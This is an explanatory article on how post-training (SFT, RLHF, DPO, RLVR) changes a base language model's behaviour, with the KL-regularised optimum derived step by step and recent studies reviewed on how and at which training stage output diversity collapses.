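# Why RLHF-tuned language models make base-model behaviour hard to intuit, and the interpretive mistakes that follow

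## Base models, tuned models and the training between them

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and code, and the result is a *base model*. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers, human preferences and other rewards to produce a *tuned model*. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are tuned models, and most people have never used any other kind of language model.

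Base and tuned models respond very differently to the same short prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gave the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, and to Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on it. Tülu 3 named George W. Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped. The base model also began with Bush, but went on to mention the governor of Florida that year, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in an internet gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Both outputs contain the right name, but the base model kept writing because it was continuing something like a long web page.

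A base model may not answer a question at all. Given "What is the capital of France?", a tuned model replies that it is Paris. In Lambert's illustration, a base model might instead continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions often appear in lists.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's tuned model InstructGPT, includes real outputs from its base model, GPT-3. When given a French request for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When asked the purpose of a list in some code, it produced four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to make a point, and they noted that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. The options are one of several ways a page containing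 that question might continue, not evidence that GPT-3 was unable to answer it.

### How a base model produces text

Language models work on *tokens*, chunks of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This list of probabilities is its output distribution for the next position. Software then draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities (*sampling*), appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole completion $y$ after a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

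$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the completion already written.

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. The table below shows the effect for "What is the capital of France?", using invented numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens.

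| Next token | What the text starts to look like | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | a list of quiz questions | 56.1% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Paris | a quiz with its answers | 31.6% | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| A | multiple-choice options | 7.9% | 15.0% | 18.4% |
| The | an answer in a full sentence | 3.5% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| I | a reply on a forum | 0.9% | 5.0% | 10.6% |

Suppose the model samples "What". The text now holds one question and the start of another, so a list of questions is much more likely than a forum thread, and the distribution for the next token shifts accordingly. Early draws influence the rest of the text in this way, so two runs from one prompt can produce different kinds of document. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the token that already ranks first. In the table, that makes another quiz question more likely and does not produce an assistant.

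### Why a base model has no single voice

Pre-training usually covers 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). At each position, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The loss measures nothing else, so truth, courtesy and consistency of opinion lower it only where they help to predict the text. The most likely continuation is usually correct in a physics textbook but usually wrong on a flat-Earth forum, where a model that put its probability on the correct statement would do worse in training.

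A model that has to predict every kind of author can't settle on the manner of one. What it needs from the prompt is evidence about what sort of document this is and who is writing it. For an ideal predictor one can write this as a weighted sum over kinds of document $d$:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_d p(d \mid \text{prompt})\; p(\text{next} \mid d, \text{prompt})$$

Putting "Q:" before the question about France and "A:" after it moves most of the weight to pages of questions and answers, and "Paris" becomes the obvious next token. A few-shot prompt, which shows several solved examples before the real task, works the same way. The formula describes how a good predictor behaves from the outside, but it doesn't establish that the network contains anything like a list of document types.

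The best-known statement of this view is "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Janus argued that a base model is a simulator, which fits none of the categories that earlier writing on AI risk had used for hypothetical systems: agents, which pursue a goal; genies, which carry out orders; and oracles, which answer questions. As Lambert summarises the argument in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a lecture on the field's folklore, a base model simulates its training distribution and generates the characters in its output, called "simulacra", but no single character is the model's identity. For example, a base model can write a liar and an honest witness in one scene without either character's habits being its own.

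Scott Alexander brought the idea to more readers in January 2023 on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He extended it to tuned models, arguing that further training leaves a simulator that plays one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. An internet drawing of the time illustrated the same point by showing the base model as a tentacled monster holding up a smiling mask.

The drawing suggests that something with its own identity sits behind the mask, but the simulator view doesn't support this. One LessWrong writer asked whether there might be only masks. The essayist Gwern replied that masks don't compute, so something beneath them must be doing the acting. Both can be right, since a network that computes every character need not be another character itself. Lambert leaves open whether post-training hides a stable agent, selects among existing personas, or creates a new default persona.

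### The stages of post-training

GPT-3 was trained to continue documents, which was a problem for a company selling access to it. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well begin writing similar requests, as Fortune (2022) reported. OpenAI's solution became the standard training method.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** keeps the pre-training objective and changes the data. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the response, token by token. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations from hired labellers. Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million examples, most of them synthetic and drawn from other models such as GPT-4o, so a turn of phrase in one tuned model may well be an inheritance from another. Each example sits inside a *chat template*, a fixed set of markers that show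 where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. After SFT those markers are themselves very strong evidence about the document: it is one in which a question gets an answer, and the author of the answer is the assistant persona. (Some models released as "base" have assistant transcripts in their pre-training data, and so lean this way before any tuning.)

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** begins with labellers ranking several responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a *reward model*, usually a copy of the SFT model altered to output a single number, to give preferred responses higher scores. InstructGPT's reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts. The labellers, some 40 contractors, agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so the signal was noisy. Finally, the language model responds to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores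 the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A KL penalty limits how far the model changes by lowering the reward as its output distribution moves away from the starting model's.

After RLHF, a model's probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how some body of text would continue. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict existing documents token by token, though only documents of one kind. RLHF scores whole responses without comparing them to a reference text, and makes the ones that score badly less likely.

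Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, but only 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. The prompt changed nothing in the network, so part of the apparent gap in ability between a base model and a tuned model comes from how well the prompt specifies the document.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses the same kind of data as RLHF, pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, but no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference model. Lambert calls DPO far simpler and cheaper to run, and estimates that it achieves roughly 80 per cent or more of what full RLHF does.

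**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces human judgement with an automatic check, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste in prose. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs the tests. Tülu 3, whose developers coined the name, used only about 10,000 prompts at this stage. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made RLVR central to training its R1 model in 2025. It also trained a variant, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

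InstructGPT's post-training took less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pre-training, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. That view is reasonable for such light post-training but is a weaker guide to newer models. DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning used about 5 per cent of its overall compute, and the share has been growing since. Lambert favours the unlocking view for light post-training but thinks it fits the compute-intensive frontier models less well.

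### What people mean by "RLHF"

RLHF made ChatGPT possible, and in early 2023 people came to use its name for all of post-training. Many still do. Strictly, the term covers only training against human preferences, and even the word "human" is now often inaccurate, since much of the feedback comes from AI models. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) compares post-training pipelines and shows how poorly the name fits them.

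| Model | Stages | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | SFT, reward model, reinforcement learning | sets the reward |
| Llama 3 (2024) | six rounds of filtering responses, SFT and DPO | only filters responses |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | none in the main stages |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | SFT and reinforcement learning, twice over | only in the final stage |

Several 2026 models add another method. Their developers train a group of specialists, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning in a field such as mathematics or coding. They then train a single student on its own outputs, pulling its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each draw on more than ten such teachers. A habit in such a model could have come from any of them. Attributing it to "RLHF" means little more than that it appeared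 after pre-training, and sometimes it was already there before. "Post-training" is a safer term for the whole process.

Another pair of outputs from Ouyang and colleagues shows why it matters to keep the stages of training apart. They asked both models what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 continued with a pumpkin that was a strong magnet and pulled the cannonball in. InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, listed the unknown factors, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. The researchers suspected that this hedging came partly from their instructions to labellers to reward epistemic humility. Someone who had used only InstructGPT might conclude that language models can't give an obvious answer, while a reader who took GPT-3's continuation as its opinion might think it believed strange things about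 pumpkins. These misreadings raise the questions of what tuning hides about the base model and which errors people make when they interpret either kind of model without asking where its behaviour came from.

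## How training on human preferences reweights a model's outputs

With perfect training, RLHF and DPO would produce the same model. It would multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Because of this exponential growth, the tuned model can give an answer almost every time even if raters only mildly preferred it.

### The objective and its optimum

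Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a complete answer and $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score. The model in training gives the answer a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and the reference model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. RLHF looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers, and the second is the KL penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

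$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The strength β fixes how much extra reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference model. That model is usually the SFT model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO. Whatever SFT did to the base model is therefore already part of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

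Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty also keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text the reward model learned from, which is the only kind it scores reliably.

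To find the optimum, write the penalty as an average over the model's answers and collect the terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

The denominator on the right isn't a probability distribution yet, because its sum over all answers, $Z(x)$, need not equal one. Dividing by that sum gives

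$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

and the whole objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the one best solution.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since it sums over every possible answer. It cancels, however, when one compares two answers to the same prompt:

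$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

DPO depends on this cancellation. Preference data consist of comparisons, so Rafailov and colleagues could fit the language model to them directly.

Some papers use the inverse of β. For example, *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) writes the same optimum with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Here, a small β always means a weak tie to the reference model.

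### An example with three answers

Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores B 0.2 higher than A and C, which tie. At β = 0.1, B's weight relative to the others is multiplied by $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2 \approx 7.39$. It rises from 0.3 to about 2.22, while A and C stay at 0.6 and 0.1. Dividing each weight by the total of 2.92 gives new probabilities of about 0.21 for A, 0.76 for B and 0.03 for C.

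| β | B's factor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | none | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.563 | 0.344 | 0.094 |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 0.206 | 0.760 | 0.034 |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 0.035 | 0.959 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | about 490 million | under 0.00000001 | almost 1 | under 0.00000001 |

The reward is the same in every row, so developers who differed only in their choice of β would release very different models. A and B are equally likely when β is about 0.29. Above that value, the output that was more likely under the reference model remains more likely, while below it the output with the higher reward becomes more likely.

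A and C have the same reward, so A stays six times as likely as C in every row. Their shares fall only because B's rises. Someone who sampled the β = 0.05 model would see A about once in 28 tries and might conclude that language models rarely produce it, although it was the reference model's most common answer.

### Preference training as Bayesian updating

This formula can be read as Bayes' rule, hence the title of Korbak and colleagues' paper. The reference model supplies the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ stands in for the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds are 2 to 1 for A over B. The evidence favours B by 7.39 to 1, so the posterior odds are about 3.7 to 1 for B.

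They also give a case where the reading is literal. Let $r$ be the log probability that a text is inoffensive, and set β to 1. Then $\exp(r)$ is that probability, and $\pi^*$ is the distribution of texts the reference model would produce given that the text is inoffensive. This fits the earlier picture of a base model as a predictor that infers the kind of document from its prompt. Preference training adds one more piece of evidence to every prompt, roughly "raters would like this answer", and the user can't delete it.

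The Bayesian analogy is looser when β is not 1. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, an observation counts once. Setting β to 0.1 raises $\exp(r)$ to the tenth power, as if ten independent observations had each provided the same evidence. Developers choose β rather than deriving it from the raters' judgments.

In practice, the Bayesian reading is mainly useful for separating two ways training can go wrong. The target $\pi^*$ may be a bad description of what people want, or training may fail to reach it. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. It doesn't explain, for instance, why reward in RLHF runs rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, and it gives little help in choosing β.

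### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

Rewards have no natural unit, so a gap of 0.2 means little by itself. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, translate it into shares of raters. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$p = \frac{\exp(r(y))}{\exp(r(y)) + \exp(r(y'))}$$

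A reward model that fits the data perfectly therefore makes $\exp(r)$ proportional to each answer's share of the raters. Substituting that into the optimum gives, for two answers,

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;p^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer the first of two answers, the reference model gives both equal probability, and β is 0.1. The raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives the majority's answer about 98 per cent of the time. Slocum and colleagues use an 80/20 split, for which the majority's share rises to 99.9999 per cent at the same β. They report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, which means raising the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

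Whether amplifying the majority preference is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. If they were all trying to pick the correct answer and some made mistakes, amplifying the majority removes noise. Slocum and colleagues trained on preference data in which raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement is probably noise. But if raters are split between two synonyms because either would do, or between two political opinions because their values differ, the optimal policy still produces one option almost every time. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the proportion of raters who prefer each option, such as a 60/40 split, so the reward is the same whether they disagreed through carelessness or because of different values.

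The proposed fix, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into two separately weighted parts. One encourages variety (the entropy of the model's outputs), and the other keeps the outputs likely under the reference model. With the variety weight at 1, the power on $p$ is also 1, and a reference model that gives both outputs equal probability would lead to a 60/40 model. In practice, the best results came between that setting and standard DPO, because quality fell as the variety weight grew.

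### When the optimum itself is narrow

Rafailov and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the KL penalty preserves diversity and prevents "mode-collapse to single high-reward answers". Korbak and colleagues had earlier made much the same claim. On this view, a model that keeps giving the same answer has been trained badly, perhaps with too little exploration or a poor optimiser.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They found that, under common settings, even a model whose training succeeded completely would concentrate its outputs on very few answers, so better optimisation would bring the model closer to collapse.

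The paper gives two reasons, both of which follow from the ratio formula. The first is that when two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities after training grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely. The same gap gives a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.01 and only 2.7 at β = 0.1, so the argument is much stronger for training with a weak penalty.

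The second reason is that answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, because their exponential reward factors cancel. Equal rewards are normal in RLVR, where every correct answer scores 1. If one correct method was a thousand times as likely as another before training, it still is at the optimum, whatever the value of β. Lowering β lets the model move further from the reference model, but the objective still doesn't reward shifting probability to the rarer method.

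To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the model was already more likely to output before training. This is good evidence of collapse, but the collapse is stronger than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that ends up producing only 2s has not reached that optimum. The training process itself must be contributing to the collapse.

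Their remedy changes the target by giving each good answer a bonus of β times the log of how many times rarer it is than the reference model's most likely good answer. If A and B in the example were both good, B would get an extra $0.1 \times \log 2 \approx 0.07$, just enough to make them equally likely. With this change, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often, with no loss of correctness. In a test on open-ended chat, the best version produced 4.62 distinct kinds of answer on average, against 3.96 and 3.88 for two standard algorithms, though a measure of difference in meaning hardly changed.

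*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a counterargument as a proof. If the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, then so does $\pi^*$, because an exponential is never zero. The paper concludes that the KL penalty "prevents mode collapse".

The proof is correct, and it doesn't conflict with GX-Chen and colleagues' result, because it defines collapse as probabilities that reach zero, while they mean probabilities too small to matter. In the 80/20 example, the minority's answer keeps a probability of one in a million, or about one in $10^{60}$ at β = 0.01. Both are above zero, but a user who sampled a hundred answers would almost certainly not see the minority's answer in either case. GX-Chen and colleagues' definition is therefore the useful one for judging a model from its outputs.

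One can also read $\pi^*$ as the smallest change to the reference model, measured by KL, that reaches a given average reward. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* points out that the objective does not require the model to cover the range of acceptable answers.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

So far, ties have been harmless, since equally good answers keep their old proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that real preference data rarely leave ties alone. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, and tend to judge it truer. If raters do this too, an ordinary answer will beat an unusual one of the same quality. Zhang and colleagues call this *typicality bias*, and model it by adding a term to the reward, written here without the $x$ and $y$:

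$$r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

(They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels.) Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, the reference model's log probability measures how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. In the optimum, the extra term becomes $\exp(\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}/\beta) = \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, which combines with the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already there:

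$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\gamma}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}/\beta}$$

Here γ stands for $1 + \alpha/\beta$, so any positive α makes it greater than one. If the same three answers now have equal true rewards and γ = 3 (α would be 0.2 at β = 0.1), cubing their reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rescaling them to sum to one gives about 0.885, 0.11 and 0.004. The tuned model is 216 times as likely to give A as C, up from 6 times in the reference model, although A is no better.

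Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and measured how likely each response was under two base models. The more likely responses got higher helpfulness ratings. The fitted α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, both ± 0.07.

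The bias appears to be real, but these numbers don't measure how large γ is in any actual model. The fit used the average log probability per token, while the formula needs the log probability of the whole answer, and HelpSteer's rating scale isn't the scale of a trained reward model. It would therefore be a mistake to put 0.57 straight into $1 + \alpha/\beta$. Some of the effect may also not be bias, since two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may well be both more predictable and more helpful.

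### Verbalized Sampling

If the narrowing happens separately for each prompt, a different prompt might avoid it. Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which involves no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of a single joke. The researchers reason that the most typical reply is the most typical joke when the user asks for one, but a varied set when the user asks for a distribution.

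In one example, a model was asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye,". Three ordinary requests each produced a story in which a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. Verbalized Sampling produced stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, drawing 30 responses for each of 100 prompts per task from models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Diversity, measured by how far apart the responses were in meaning, was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests. The larger models gained more. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

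| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more of a difference for poems and stories.

Another test used 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each, such as "Name a US state". When asked directly, the models kept answering California and Texas. With Verbalized Sampling, they gave a wider range of answers, in proportions closer to their frequencies in a public pre-training corpus. Nearly all of the answers were still correct.

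The model writes the probabilities in these replies as text, and they may not match the ones it computes internally. The items in a list can also differ because the model avoids repeating earlier ones. So the experiments don't prove that the method recovers the base model's distribution, or that typicality bias caused the narrowing, but they do show that much of the variety was still available. On a version of Tülu 3 after DPO, Verbalized Sampling kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity in poems, while direct requests kept about a quarter.

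### Why the change is not just a lower temperature

Changing the temperature also raises probabilities to a power and rescales them. In the special case where answers are a single token long and have equal true rewards, a tuned model is exactly equivalent to its base model at a lower temperature, with γ = 3 corresponding to a temperature of 1/3.

The equivalence doesn't hold for longer answers, because temperature acts on one token at a time and the formula acts on whole answers. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two are the same. In an example adapted from their paper, a model asked to name a city answers Rome with probability 0.4, New York with 0.3 and New Delhi with 0.3, and "New" is a separate token.

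| Answer | Reference model | Whole answers to the power 3 | Temperature 1/3 on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| New York | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| New Delhi | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Rome is the most likely whole answer, so raising whole-answer probabilities to a power favours it. But the most likely first token is "New", at 0.6, and a low temperature sharpens that choice before the model gets to "York" or "Delhi", so Rome ends up as the least likely answer. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the exact condition for the two methods to agree. Temperature rescales the probabilities at every token, and the product of the rescaling constants must be the same for every answer. Here that product is 0.28 for Rome and 0.07 for New York and New Delhi.

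When true rewards differ, the equivalence with a temperature change fails even for single-token answers. Temperature never changes which token ranks first, so no temperature setting on the reference model can make B overtake A, as it did in the original example. For the same reason, raising the tuned model's temperature won't recover the reference model. It moves the probabilities 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03 toward equal thirds, but B remains the most likely throughout.

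Sharpening whole answers can improve a base model's results without any training. Karan and Du approximated it by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and tending to keep the likelier versions. This nearly matched reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems and beat it on some coding tasks that the reinforcement learning had not covered. At least some of what reinforcement learning adds to reasoning therefore seems to come from reweighting answers the base model could already produce.

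### How real training departs from the optimum

In practice, training only approximates $\pi^*$. RLHF often does this with an algorithm called PPO, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. PPO learns only from answers that the current model produces, so an excellent answer that never appears in the samples gets no direct reinforcement, however much $\pi^*$ would raise its probability.

The path that training takes also matters, because an answer that starts out more likely can pull further ahead of an equally good one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simplified model in which the push on each answer equals its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose A and B are both correct and receive a reward of 1, while C is wrong and receives 0. With the usual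 starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average reward is 0.9, so A gets a push of 0.06 and B gets only 0.03.

This may be what happened in the runs that settled on a single number. Sinha and colleagues' claim that such collapse is inevitable is too strong for RLHF, because they derived it without a KL penalty, which pushes the model back toward the reference model. The drift also depends on some answers being worse than others. It slows as C disappears, and there would be no drift if all three answers earned the same reward.

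*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence that standard methods minimise, which it says reinforces the first good solution found. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible model could match a target with many good answers under either direction. These claims don't directly conflict, because a model can get stuck during training even when its target includes many good answers.

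More data would help with some of these problems. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, gave four small tuned models further SFT on people's answers to social surveys. Three of the models initially repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents did. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. SFT targets the human distribution, so a better fit means more realistic variety. Preference training instead brings the model closer to $\pi^*$, and more data won't widen $\pi^*$ if it is narrow.

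The reward model is the last source of error, because the exponential also amplifies its mistakes. If the reward model scores answers containing a certain phrase 0.2 too high, then at β = 0.1 the optimum makes those answers 7.4 times as likely relative to the rest, even if no rater cared about the phrase.

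## How much outputs narrow, and at which training stage

The outputs of the tuned 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models keep little more than a third of their base model's variety in meaning. Most of the loss appears at SFT, before preference training, so the exponential reweighting in RLHF and DPO can't fully explain it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could trace the loss in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* because Olmo 3's developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after every stage.

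### Three routes from one base model

The study covers 13 checkpoints: the base model and 12 models trained from it. Three come from the Think route, whose SFT data are about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by only two other models. Three come from the Instruct route, whose SFT data have no reasoning traces and draw on more sources, including several versions of GPT. Both routes continue with DPO and then RLVR. The remaining six, called RL-Zero, were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, without SFT or DPO.

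Each model generated 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Olmo 3's developers recommend a temperature of 1.0 for the base model, so its outputs probably look less varied here than they would in normal use.

To compare meanings, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Their main measure of diversity is the average distance between the $K = 16$ outputs:

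$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the list for output $i$, and the cosine is 1 for texts with the same meaning and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the outputs fall into two groups of eight, identical within each group and unrelated across groups, then 64 of the 120 pairs differ and $D$ is 0.53.

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

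| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stage at which diversity disappears depends on the training data as well as the method. The Think and Instruct models go through the same three methods, but DPO removes much more diversity from Instruct because Think has little left by then.

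The comparison is complicated because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already been through SFT. The −38 is therefore a fall of 62 followed by a partial recovery. More SFT, on broader data, made a narrowed model more varied, but we can't tell from this how much diversity the base model would have lost if it had been trained directly on the Instruct data.

RL-Zero training hardly changed the model's quality, so RL-Zero's 93 per cent isn't evidence that reinforcement learning improves a model without narrowing it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got 56 per cent right on a single attempt, the RL-Zero models 50 to 61 per cent, and Think 93 per cent. An AI judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time. Training that has so little effect on a model's quality can be expected to have little effect on its variety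 too.

### Other model families

Outputs also narrow most during SFT in several other pipelines. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 language models 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree", and found that 95 per cent of the trees named were oaks. Parikh also measured how often open models gave the most common answer among the 105 models at each stage of training. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share was 23 per cent in the base model, 54 per cent after SFT, 58 per cent after DPO and 57 per cent after reinforcement learning. Part of the increase after SFT comes from the model learning to answer requests, since the base model was completing raw text.

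Later stages matter more on some measures. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that diversity fell at every training stage of OLMo 2 7B, using a metric that needs no embedding model. Measures of wording and meaning agreed. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, at sizes up to 72 billion parameters, wrote substantially less varied stories than the base versions. In most of the comparisons, the larger models lost the most variety.

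### Varied wording, similar content

A reader may not notice that a model keeps making the same point if the wording changes each time. Karouzos and colleagues used four measures, which gave sharply different results on story-writing prompts.

| Measure | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of word sequences | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Distance in meaning ($D$) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
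| Effective number of different stories, out of 16 | 6.9 | about 2.6 | about 2.6 |
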